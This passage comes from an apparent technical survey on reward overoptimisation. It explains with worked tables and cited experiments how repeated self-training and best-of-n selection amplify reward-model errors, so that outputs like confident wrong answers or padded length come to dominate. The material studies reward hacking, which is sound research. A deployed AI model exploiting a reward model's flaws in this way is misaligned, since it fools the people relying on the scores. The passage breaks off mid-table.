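After $T$ rounds the exponent is $n^T$, so the model's outputs have the same distribution as best-of-$n^T$ sampling from the base model. Similarly, in a knockout tournament, the best of four winners, each the best of its own group of four, is the best of all 16. Training needs far fewer than $n^T$ samples per prompt because each round samples from a model that already matches the previous round's winners. For example, six rounds with $n = 4$ use 24 samples per training prompt and are equivalent to best-of-4,096 sampling.

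An error can grow quickly this way, as with the previous section's top-scoring string of odd tokens, which makes up 0.1% of the base model's outputs and has a true reward of −5. The table gives calculated values and assumes exact training on the best of 4 in each round.

| Round | Equivalent n | Samples drawn per training prompt | Share of the bad output | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
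| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.4% | 1.01 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 1.6% | 1.66 |
| 3 | 64 | 12 | 6.2% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 23% | 1.06 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 20 | 64% | −2.04 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 24 | 98% | −4.86 |

True reward peaks in the third round, when the bad output is still only 6% of what the model writes. By the fifth round, the model is much worse than the base model. If the developer had instead made a single best-of-24 choice, the user would have received the bad output 2.4% of the time, and the average true reward would have been 1.78.

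While an output is rare, each round of best of 4 multiplies its share by almost four, so starting a thousand times rarer delays its takeover by only about five rounds.

The earlier results about large n also apply to repeated rounds of retraining. If the reward model's errors are independent normal noise, true reward keeps rising from round to round. If the reward model instead greatly overrates one output in 200, and each round uses best of 4, almost all outputs are overrated ones by the fifth round.

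Sessa and colleagues tested the equivalence on a model that summarises news articles. They trained some versions towards a single best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 target, and others towards a repeated best-of-2 or best-of-4 target that they updated every 1,000 training steps. Versions with a single target stopped improving, sooner for smaller n, while those with a repeated target kept improving. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, both kinds reached about the same reward rank, as the equivalence predicts. The training combined imitation of the winners with a reinforcement-learning term, so it was not pure self-training, and all the scores were proxy rewards. Google DeepMind trained its Gemma 1.1 models with a version of the method that repeatedly targets the best of 2.

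### Exponential weights and fixed thresholds

Exponential weights also accumulate, because each round applies the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After T rounds,

$$p_T(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{T r(y)/\beta}$$

which is the same as one round at the lower temperature β/T. In the egg example, two rounds with β = 1 therefore give the result listed earlier for β = 0.5: answer C, the confident guide that says twelve minutes, has a 70% share, and true reward is 0.20. A third round takes C to 81% and true reward to −0.03. The first round raised true reward from 0.30 to 0.47, so a developer who stopped there would have seen only the benefit.

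This formula also describes the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The model that maximises average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base model is proportional to $p_0 e^{r/\beta}$. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that T rounds at temperature 1 therefore match reinforcement learning with β = 1/T. Each further round amounts to weakening the penalty, even if the developer changes no settings.

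Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, call this effect accumulated tilting and describe it in the training of image generators. The methods they study limit how far the model moves from a reference copy of itself, but also keep updating the copy, so the model can move a little further each time. In one experiment that rewarded legible text, when the copy followed the model quickly, the model ended up drawing plain text on flat backgrounds.

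Training on egg answers that score above a fixed threshold of 1.5, however, leaves the model giving B and C half the time each. Every answer then passes the threshold, so a second round changes nothing and true reward stays at 0.75. Compounding requires a rule that still favors some of the surviving outputs over others. Best-of-n selection and exponential weights do this, and so does a rising threshold, as in the method of Gulcehre and colleagues. Once the threshold passes 2.0, only C is left and true reward is −0.5.

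### Where repeated retraining ends up

Ferbach and colleagues proved what happens when retraining is repeated indefinitely. They had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which offers users four pictures per request. The pictures users choose end up online and become training data for later models. In each round they analyze, the model produces K samples, someone chooses one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, and the next model trains on the chosen samples. As K grows, this selection approaches exponential weighting with β = 1.

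Their first result concerns the average of $e^r$, which rises in every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\text{variance of } e^{r}}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the base model can reach. Progress is fast while outputs differ widely in reward and stops only when they all have the same reward. Their convergence theorem then identifies the limit: the model keeps only outputs with reward $r_*$, in the same proportions to one another as in the base model.

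The theorem assumes that each round fits the chosen samples exactly, that the supply of samples is unlimited, that rewards have an upper limit, and that the base model gives the highest-reward outputs some probability. It doesn't assume that the reward is correct. The paper's title mentions human preferences because *r* stands for the preferences of whoever chooses the samples. If a reward model chooses them, the same proof shows that training converges on the outputs the reward model scores highest. In the egg example, the model ends up giving answer C every time.

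Language models formally meet the last assumption, since they give every string of tokens some probability. But reaching the limit can take too many rounds to matter in practice. The best token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found in their search had a log-probability of about −1,340. Even if its share grew fourfold in every round of best of 4, it would need about 970 rounds to become common. In the few rounds that developers typically run, the errors that matter are on outputs that the base model already produces occasionally.

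Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 and retrained the generator on them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the generator eventually produced almost only airplanes, as the theorem predicts. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward favors no class explicitly, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions grew more and more unequal. When two thirds of each round's training data were real images, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the reward still rose before levelling off.

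*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem by proving that repeated best-of-n selection converges for any n of at least 2, provided that the base model gives every output some probability. No other model would win more than half of its comparisons against the limiting model, as judged by the reward model. If developers blend each round's model with the base model in suitable proportions, the process still converges, but to a model that balances win rate against closeness to the base model.

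Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that an arbitrarily small error in the reward can make repeated retraining converge to a distribution that shares no outputs with the error-free limit. This can happen if the base model gives some probability to outputs whose reward is just below the maximum. Suppose that two equally common answers deserve rewards of 2.01 and 2.00, and the reward model adds 0.02 to the second. Retraining then converges on the second answer. With exponential weights at β = 1, this takes hundreds of rounds, because the odds shift by only 1% each round. With best of 4, the first answer's share falls to 6% after one round and 0.0015% after two, because selection depends on the ranking, not the size of the gap.

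When the reward model's errors are small, this instability can lower true reward only slightly. If no score is wrong by more than η, the answer that wins in the limit is at most 2η worse than the best one, because the reward model can overrate the winner by at most η and underrate the best answer by at most η. In the example the loss is 0.01. Small errors can still decide which style or opinion the model settles on and how varied its answers remain. Serious harm requires a large error on an answer the model can produce, such as answer C, which the reward model overrates by 3 points.

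### Random and systematic errors in a verifier

A worked calculation with the verifier from the previous section shows which errors compound. The verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the base model is right 30% of the time. Training on accepted answers multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, from 3:7 to about 1.9:1. The model is then right 65.9% of the time, which is also the ceiling for best-of-n sampling with this verifier. The effect of further rounds of training depends on whether a wrong answer that passed once will pass again.

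| How the verifier errs | Right after 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random errors on every check | 65.9% | 89.7% | 97.5% | 100% |
| The same right and wrong answers pass every time | 65.9% | 65.9% | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| A fifth of wrong answers always pass; right answers still fail at random | 65.9% | 63.4% | 61.0% | 0% |
| The same answers pass every time, the wrong ones among them score highest, and training keeps the best of 4 | 43.2% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 0% |

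In the first row, a wrong answer has to pass a new check by luck in every round. Three rounds have the same effect as keeping only answers that pass three independent checks, which 73% of right answers and 0.8% of wrong ones would do. Retraining exceeds the best-of-n ceiling because that ceiling assumes only one check per sample. A developer who used best-of-n sampling and required three passes could also reach 97.5%, but would have to draw about 4.5 samples for each one that qualifies.

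In the second row, the model's answers after the first round are all ones the verifier accepts, so further selection has no effect and the errors persist without growing.

In the third row, right answers have a 10% chance of being rejected in each round, while the persuasive wrong answers are never rejected, so the share of wrong answers slowly grows. By the eighth round most answers are wrong, and by the sixteenth the model is worse than the base model. In general, T rounds multiply each answer's probability by its acceptance rate to the power T, before rescaling. The answers with the highest acceptance rate eventually dominate, even if the verifier is right about most answers. A strict verifier that sometimes rejects right answers can therefore make the model worse over many rounds if a few wrong answers reliably pass.

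In the last row, a ranking replaces the pass mark. The persuasive wrong answers make up 14% of the base model's output, and because they now outscore everything else, best-of-4 selection raises their share to 45% after one round and 91% after two.

Fresh random errors are harmless in the long run only on questions that the model sometimes gets right. In the earlier example with two equal groups of questions, accuracy on the group that the model initially gets right 60% of the time rises to 87%, 97% and then 99% over three rounds. Accuracy on the group that it never gets right stays at zero, because multiplying odds of zero by 4.5 still gives zero, so average accuracy never exceeds 50%. The verifier also accepts a fifth of the wrong answers in the second group each round, so the model keeps training on them.

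### When a fixed reward model's errors act as random

A learned reward model always gives the same text the same score, so all of its errors would compound under exact retraining. The first row of the table can still describe practice well, because fine-tuning rarely teaches a model to reproduce whole texts. It mostly makes features more common, such as a tone, a length or a way of setting out a calculation. In the next round the model writes new texts with those features, and each new text receives a new error.

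The effect of a feature on training then depends on the average error over many texts that have it. Suppose the reward model scores 10,000 answers, half of them with bullet points, and its errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The average errors of the two halves will typically differ by about 0.02, and the difference may well favor the other half in the next round. If the reward model also gives bullet points a bonus of 0.5, averaging doesn't reduce it, and it favors bullet points in every round. Retraining thus averages out random errors and compounds systematic ones, while best-of-n sampling doesn't average errors over many texts.

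This argument has limits, because errors stop acting as random when the same texts recur, which happens when outputs are very short or the model memorises its training samples. Several passes over one batch, as in the method of Gulcehre and colleagues, make memorisation more likely. Retraining also tends to narrow the range of outputs. A model that mostly gives the same few answers to a prompt will keep producing texts that the reward model has already scored, and the errors in those scores, random at first, then compound like any others.

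Human raters, by contrast, do vary from one judgement to the next. Zhao and colleagues include such variation in their analysis by adding noise ε to the reward, so that under exponential weighting each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor proportional to

$$Q = e^{r}\, E[e^{\varepsilon}]$$

If the noise has the same distribution for every output, the second term is a constant and the limit doesn't change. But if people disagree about some outputs more than others, the divisive ones gain an advantage even when the noise averages zero, because an enthusiastic rating adds more weight under this rule than a hostile one takes away. With normal noise of standard deviation σ, the advantage equals σ²/2 points of reward. If two answers are equally good, but raters agree on one and their ratings of the other have a standard deviation of 2, each round multiplies the ratio of the divisive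 answer to the other by 7.4.

### Finite samples, imperfect fitting and retained data

A model can only learn from outputs it has sampled. With one training prompt and four samples, an output with a probability of 0.1% has a 0.4% chance of appearing in the first round. The exact calculation gives the output's average growth, but in most runs the output would not appear at all, and in a few it would quickly dominate. With 7,500 prompts, about 30 of the 30,000 samples in each round would be the bad output if it can occur in answer to any prompt, so its growth would be close to the calculated average. Finite sampling therefore protects against errors on outputs that are extremely rare across the whole training set, but hardly at all against errors on outputs that occur once in a thousand samples.

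Finite samples also add errors of their own, which have nothing to do with the reward model. Each round copies the previous model from a limited number of examples, and the inaccuracies build up. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, analysed retraining without any selection. In their upper bound on the total error, the inaccuracy of one round is multiplied by

$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^{i}}{\alpha}$$

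where α is the share of real data in each round and i is the number of rounds. With almost no real data, this factor is close to the number of rounds, so it reaches 20 after 20 rounds. With 10% real data it is 8.8 after 20 rounds and never exceeds 10.

Imperfect fitting usually weakens selection. In another experiment on news summaries, Sessa and colleagues compared fine-tuning on best-of-8 winners alone with training that also pushed the model away from outputs unlikely under the best-of-8 distribution. Fine-tuning on the winners alone reached lower reward ranks. A model that only partly learns what the winners have in common gains less from a good reward model and picks up less of a bad one's errors. These reductions may not be equal. Length and stock phrases are probably easier to learn than correct reasoning, in which case imperfect fitting would preserve more of the error than of the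 improvement.

Developers often mix in some original data, which can stop the compounding. Suppose that in each round a share α of the training data comes from the base model and the rest consists of best-of-4 winners. Each round then multiplies the frequency of a rare, top-ranked output by about 4(1 − α). With 80% base data, this factor is below 1, and the bad output from the first table settles at about 0.4%. With 50%, the factor is 2, and the bad output rises to 46% of what the model writes.

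Zhao and colleagues proved a general version of this condition for selection from K candidates. If more than (K − 1)/K of the data comes from a fixed source, which for K = 4 means more than 75%, the process converges and small reward errors have small effects. With K = 4 and 80% fixed data, score errors of at most 0.1 can change at most 10% of the model's output, however many rounds the process runs. A major drawback is that four fifths of the training data is then no better than the base model's own answers.

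### Errors that spread between prompts

All of these theorems treat each prompt separately. Under that assumption, an error in the reward model's scores for cooking questions would change only the answers to cooking questions. But real models use the same weights for every prompt, so behavior learned on some prompts can appear on others.

A simple calculation shows how far retraining could spread an error in the reward model. Suppose that the base model uses headings in 20% of its answers, and that the reward model wrongly ranks answers with headings first on 30% of prompts but correctly ignores headings on the rest. Suppose also that the model can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, so it learns a single rate of using headings. In the first round, best-of-4 winners have headings 59% of the time on the prompts where the reward model errs and 20% of the time on the others, an average of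 32%. Over the next four rounds, the rate rises to 46%, 59%, 71% and 79%. By then, most of the answers that gained headings are to prompts on which the reward model made no mistake about headings.

Best-of-4 sampling with the same reward model would leave headings at 20% on the unaffected prompts, because it chooses each response using only the scores for that prompt. Real models can often distinguish between kinds of prompt, so the spread would usually be smaller than in this example. Spreading is also not always bad, since training depends on good behavior carrying over to new prompts. But it can carry systematic errors to prompts that the errors did not originally affect, which best-of-n sampling cannot do.

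The image experiments of Zhu and colleagues are consistent with this kind of spread. They tested an earlier method, DiffusionNFT, by training a model with one reward and then measuring quality on a separate, general set of prompts with ImageReward, a learned model of human preferences. The ImageReward score was 0.63 after training for the correct arrangement of objects, but −0.81 after training for legible text, although text accuracy had reached 97%. A habit that raised the reward on text-rendering prompts had apparently made pictures worse on other prompts. However, DiffusionNFT is reinforcement learning rather than plain self-training, and Zhu and colleagues did not trace particular errors from one set of prompts to the other.

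### Fine-tuning on reference answers

In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2026) compare best-of-n sampling with supervised fine-tuning theoretically, using strings of zeros and ones as a simplified model of text. For best-of-n sampling, they train a verifier on base-model outputs labelled right or wrong. For fine-tuning, they train the model on reference answers that earn full reward. Their results may not settle the choice between best-of-n sampling and retraining on high-reward samples.

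If some model in the available class fits the reference answers perfectly, fine-tuning learns faster, with an error bound that grows only with the logarithm of the answer's length. When an answer is judged by its last token, as with a final numerical answer, the error of best-of-n sampling can grow in proportion to length, because a verifier for long answers is harder to learn.

If no available model fits perfectly, fine-tuning can fail completely. In one construction with only two candidate models, fine-tuning selects the one that never ends with the right token over the one that always does. This happens because fine-tuning evaluates each predicted token given the correct tokens before it, while in use the model continues from its own earlier tokens, including its mistakes. Best-of-n sampling still has a useful guarantee in this setting if the best available verifier is accurate enough.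 It can also learn faster when the reference answers vary at random in their intermediate steps.

These results don't show how self-training handles reward-model errors, because no reward model selects the fine-tuning data. They assume training answers that earn full reward, whereas about a third of the accepted answers in the verifier example above are wrong. The advantage that Somerstep and colleagues find for fine-tuning thus comes from good reference answers. The failure they describe may also be milder in self-training, at least in the early rounds, since a model's own outputs should be easier for it to imitate than someone else's.

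Their analysis of best-of-n sampling is more directly relevant, since it includes an imperfect verifier. For a task with right and wrong answers, the chance of returning a wrong one is at most about

$$2n \times (\text{verifier's error rate}) + (1-p)^n$$

where p is the base model's chance of a right answer, taken here to be equal for all questions. With p = 30% and a verifier that misjudges 1% of base-model outputs, the bound is lowest at n = 8, where it guarantees at least 78% right answers. At n = 50 it guarantees nothing. The verifier used throughout this section misjudges 17% of outputs, and for it the bound is useless at every n, even though the exact calculation gives a success rate close to 66%. The gap arises because the bound has to cover the worst case, in which the outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts always beat the right ones.

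## Experiments in which a second reward model plays the truth

The mathematics makes the outcome depend on how good the outputs at the very top of a reward model's ranking really are. It would take a great many human ratings to measure this at every degree of selection. Researchers therefore often use a second, larger reward model in place of people:

1. They choose a large reward model, the *gold* model, and treat its scores as the truth.
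2. The base model writes pairs of answers, and the gold model's scores decide which answer in each pair counts as better.
3. They train smaller reward models, the *proxies*, on these comparisons.
4. They select or train against a proxy and score the resulting outputs with the gold model too.

The gold model can easily score any number of outputs, so researchers can measure the true reward, here called the *gold reward*, at every n or training step. They usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture fully, and the difference in size imitates this limitation.

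### The first measurements

Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. The base model, with 1.2 billion parameters, answered a broad range of written instructions. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the one with the higher gold score was always labelled as better, so the labels contained no noise. The researchers trained each proxy on 90,000 of the pairs and used the rest for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

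The team then optimized against each proxy in two ways, best-of-n sampling and PPO without a KL penalty. Under both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

Scores change more erratically on a single question, and the smooth curves appear only when many questions are averaged. For example, a 12-million-parameter proxy was used to select answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, it selected "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it selected an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

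### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. With the base model's average reward set to zero, these formulas fitted best:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted gold rewards in new data up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They found no equally good formula for the proxy rewards. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the base model.

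The coefficient α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly further selection reduces it. If β were zero, best-of-n sampling would behave as it does under independent normal noise. In the earlier table for that case, the true gain divided by the square root of the KL divergence stays between 0.91 and 0.94 at every n, so the gain is nearly linear in d. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the part of the error that acts like noise. They attribute β mostly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data.

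Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the location of the maximum.) Gold reward is back at the base model's level at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. For PPO the slope is α − β − β ln d, so

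$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and the gain is gone at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

In an invented example, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, and α = 0.26 and β = 0.1 for PPO. These values reproduce the pattern that Gao and colleagues found.

| n | KL (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, PPO at the same KL |
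|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 25 | 2.26 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | −0.10 | 0.46 |

Best-of-n sampling peaks at n = 25 (d = 1.5, or 2.25 nats) and drops below the base model once n passes about 22,000. PPO peaks at 24.5 nats with a gold reward of 0.50 and drops below the base model at 181 nats.

### Comparing PPO with best-of-n sampling

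The last row of the table is a misleading comparison because PPO uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same effect. This makes PPO look far more resistant to reward-model errors. Best-of-n sampling stays close to the base model, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step builds on the previous ones, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence comes from changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward.

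Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, although it works well for comparing runs of the same method. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point more generally. A method can move far from the base model in directions where the evaluator remains accurate, and a small move can be harmful if it concentrates probability on a nearby flaw.

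Proxy reward is a better basis for comparing the two methods, since both raise it directly. The two gold reward curves look much more alike when plotted against it. PPO starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needs a bigger rise in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n sampling. But its gold reward later peaks higher, so PPO gives the better result if a developer stops training at the right time.

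Stopping at the right time matters more for PPO than for best-of-n sampling. If KL divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, d grows in proportion to the steps, and the fitted curve reaches zero at e times the peak's d. A run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would then lose the whole gain. In the worked case, best-of-n sampling would have to increase from 25 to about 22,000 samples per question to lose its whole gain. A developer could train for too long by accident, but would be unlikely to draw that many samples without noticing the expense.

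A KL penalty did not improve this trade-off. For a given KL divergence, it allowed a higher proxy reward but no measurably higher gold reward, so its effect was similar to that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Larger reward models, more data and larger base models

Larger proxies did better under both methods. As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly for both, which made the improvement predictable. For PPO, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, so proxy size affected only how soon and how steeply the gains eroded.

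More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold reward, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

The size of the base model had little effect on how much selection exploited the proxy, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter model started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from selection. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly equal. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy faster.

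### How much selection a given amount of data supports

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a proxy learns from M comparisons and the outputs may move at most K nats from the base model, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

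$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

Their derivation uses a simplified world with a fixed collection of possible answers. Each answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the answers is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Two separate limits produce this bound, and the first comes from the KL budget. A base model with no information about rewards gets the average reward, and a shift of K nats can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most σ√(2K), where σ is its standard deviation. A shift of 2 nats, for example, can raise it by at most two standard deviations.

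The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, about 2pM of which are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so the best possible policy picks the best of those 2pM. On average, that answer is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

With p = 1%, the second limit is 3.6 standard deviations for 30,000 comparisons and 4.2 for 300,000, so ten times the data raises it by about a sixth. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the bound, and prove that noisy labels don't change the form of the law.

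The practical rule is to let K grow like ln(pM). A smaller K leaves some information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks selecting for the proxy's mistakes. For best-of-n sampling, K is close to ln n − 1, so the rule means raising n in proportion to the number of comparisons. A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons can use about ten times as many samples per question, which raises K by about 2.3 nats. The rule doesn't give a starting value for n, because p is an idealised quantity that nobody can measure directly, so the developer would first have to find the best n for one reward model by testing.

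To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts that people had sent to a chatbot comparison site. This gave 300 separate pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these, adding all the pairs from a prompt at once. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached at any n they tried.

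For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. This is strong evidence for a logarithm. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a line in ln M explained 99.0% and the difference was not statistically significant. The two are hard to distinguish because √(ln M) is almost linear in ln M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) fit better than ln M when labels were free of noise. With noisy labels, about a third of which disagreed with the gold ranking, the fits were slightly looser, and ln M fit marginally better for the smallest proxy.

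These fits concern the height of the peak, and the researchers found each peak using the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have. They report no fit for the location of the peak, so the rule for choosing K rests mainly on the theory. The theory also gives only an upper bound that levels off as K grows, so it doesn't describe how far gold reward falls when someone selects too hard.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with *exponential tilting*, which applies the exponential weights of reward-weighted self-training to the 8,192 answers without training a model. The square-root law fitted almost as well, explaining 99.1%, 98.9% and 97.0% of the variation for the three proxies with noise-free labels.

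Several exact rounds of exponential weighting equal one round at a lower temperature, so a sweep over temperatures also covers repeated rounds in the ideal case. The test thus suggests that the amount of comparison data limits ideal self-training in much the same way as it limits best-of-n sampling. But reweighting a fixed pool can't reproduce errors that arise in fine-tuning or spread from one prompt to another. It also can't move more than ln 8,192, or about 9 nats, from the base model.

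### From PPO to self-training

Gao and colleagues did not test self-training, and their PPO results are a poor substitute because PPO also makes low-reward samples less likely and keeps drawing new samples as the model changes. Their best-of-n curve may be a better guide to self-training. If each round of training on the best of 4 reproduced the distribution of winners exactly, eight rounds would be equivalent to best-of-65,536 sampling. In the worked case above, gold reward would peak around the second round and fall below the base model's in the eighth. Real fine-tuning is inexact, but nobody appears to have measured how far it departs from this curve over several rounds.

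In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) came closest to directly comparing best-of-n sampling with self-training. They used the same reward model for best-of-n sampling, PPO and a single round of training on best-of-n winners, which they call expert iteration. In place of a gold reward model, they used 13 simulated annotators, made by giving different prompts to GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. They also repeated the whole process with human annotators. The table shows how often annotators preferred each system's answers to those of Davinci003, with margins of error just under two points.

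| System | Simulated annotators | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| One round of expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Best-of-1,024 sampling | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |

Expert iteration, which trains on the highest-reward samples, gave a smaller benefit than best-of-n sampling, which returns them directly. Its gain was about 60% of the gain from best-of-n with simulated annotators and about 20% with human annotators, where its lead over the base model was within the margin of error.

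Dubois and colleagues found that both procedures worked best at about the same n. Best-of-n sampling did best with n around 16, and expert iteration did best when trained on the best of 16 samples rather than the best of 4 or 128. The theory predicts this match for a single round.

The previous section left open whether imperfect fine-tuning preserves a reward model's errors better than it preserves real improvements, and their figures on answer length bear on this. In the version with human annotators, answers averaged 278 characters from the base model, 565 from best-of-16, and 458 from the model trained on best-of-16 winners. Training reproduced 63% of the added length but only about a fifth of the added preference, which is consistent with length being easier to learn than quality. In the simulated version, however, training kept similar shares of the added length and the added preference.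 The human annotators also preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, so length is not purely an error.

In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) came close to the missing experiment. They used the same proxy reward model to choose the best of 128 answers and to choose training data, then scored the results with a separate gold model. A selection rule that returned answers with higher gold reward also produced a better model after training. But they trained with direct preference optimisation, which pushes the model towards the chosen answer and away from the lowest-scoring one, so the result may not apply to training on the chosen answers alone.

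No published study appears to have used the same proxy for both best-of-n sampling and several rounds of self-training while tracking gold reward. Such an experiment would show directly whether errors compound over rounds as the mathematics predicts.

### The gold model is not a person

The riddle about holes and water shows that a gold model can be wrong. In best-of-n sampling with 30,000 samples, the proxy chose an answer describing a pothole as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold model scored this answer 0.55 and the correct answer, "A sponge", 0.48, so by the experiment's measure, selection had improved the answer.

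Errors in the gold model matter most when the proxy shares them. The proxies and the gold model in the 2022 experiments were all GPT-3 models, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels. If the gold model overrates confident nonsense, a proxy will learn to do the same, and selecting for confident nonsense will raise the gold score and look like progress. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, so gold-model experiments probably understate the harm from flaws that many reward models share.

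The consistency of the labels can also change the result. When Dubois and colleagues trained the reward model on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt and used the same prompt to judge the answers, they saw no overoptimisation, and best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO. Human annotators gave the opposite ranking, and beyond some point, more selection lowered their preference for the outputs. The single prompt agreed with people slightly more often than the pool of simulated annotators did, but its labels almost never contradicted each other. The simulation showed the same decline as the human data only after the researchers flipped labels at random, and 25% was the lowest of the rates they tried that produced it.

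Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation even with perfectly consistent labels, so noise is not its only cause. But their proxies were much smaller than the gold model, and some were tiny. The proxy in AlpacaFarm had 7 billion parameters and, in the GPT-4 version, learned to imitate a very consistent judge. The n at which gold reward peaks therefore depends partly on the proxy size and label noise the experimenters chose, so a developer can't simply copy it.

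Comparisons between methods seem to transfer better. Dubois and colleagues ranked their systems with both simulated and human feedback, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. The trained models did not transfer as well. A PPO model trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of comparisons when people judged it, slightly less than the 44% won by the model it started from.

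## Comparisons across many reward models

An obvious way to choose among ready-made reward models is by *accuracy*, the share of test prompts on which a reward model scores the best answer highest. To test whether accuracy predicts results, several studies have compared reward models while keeping the language model and the procedure fixed.

### Accuracy as a guide to best-of-16 sampling and PPO

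*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. On most prompts the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers then had a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each question from seven other test sets, and let each reward model choose among them. Most of these questions have checkable answers, so the true reward did not depend on a second reward model.

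Reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their best-of-16 results, so the benchmark accounts for about three quarters of the variation in those results between reward models. The choice of language model probably raised the correlation. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger language models, but these got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less.

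They also trained the same language model by PPO with 17 of the reward models. The model scored 54.1 before PPO. The PPO scores are averages over nine tasks and the best-of-16 scores are averages over seven, so the two columns below can't be compared with each other.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
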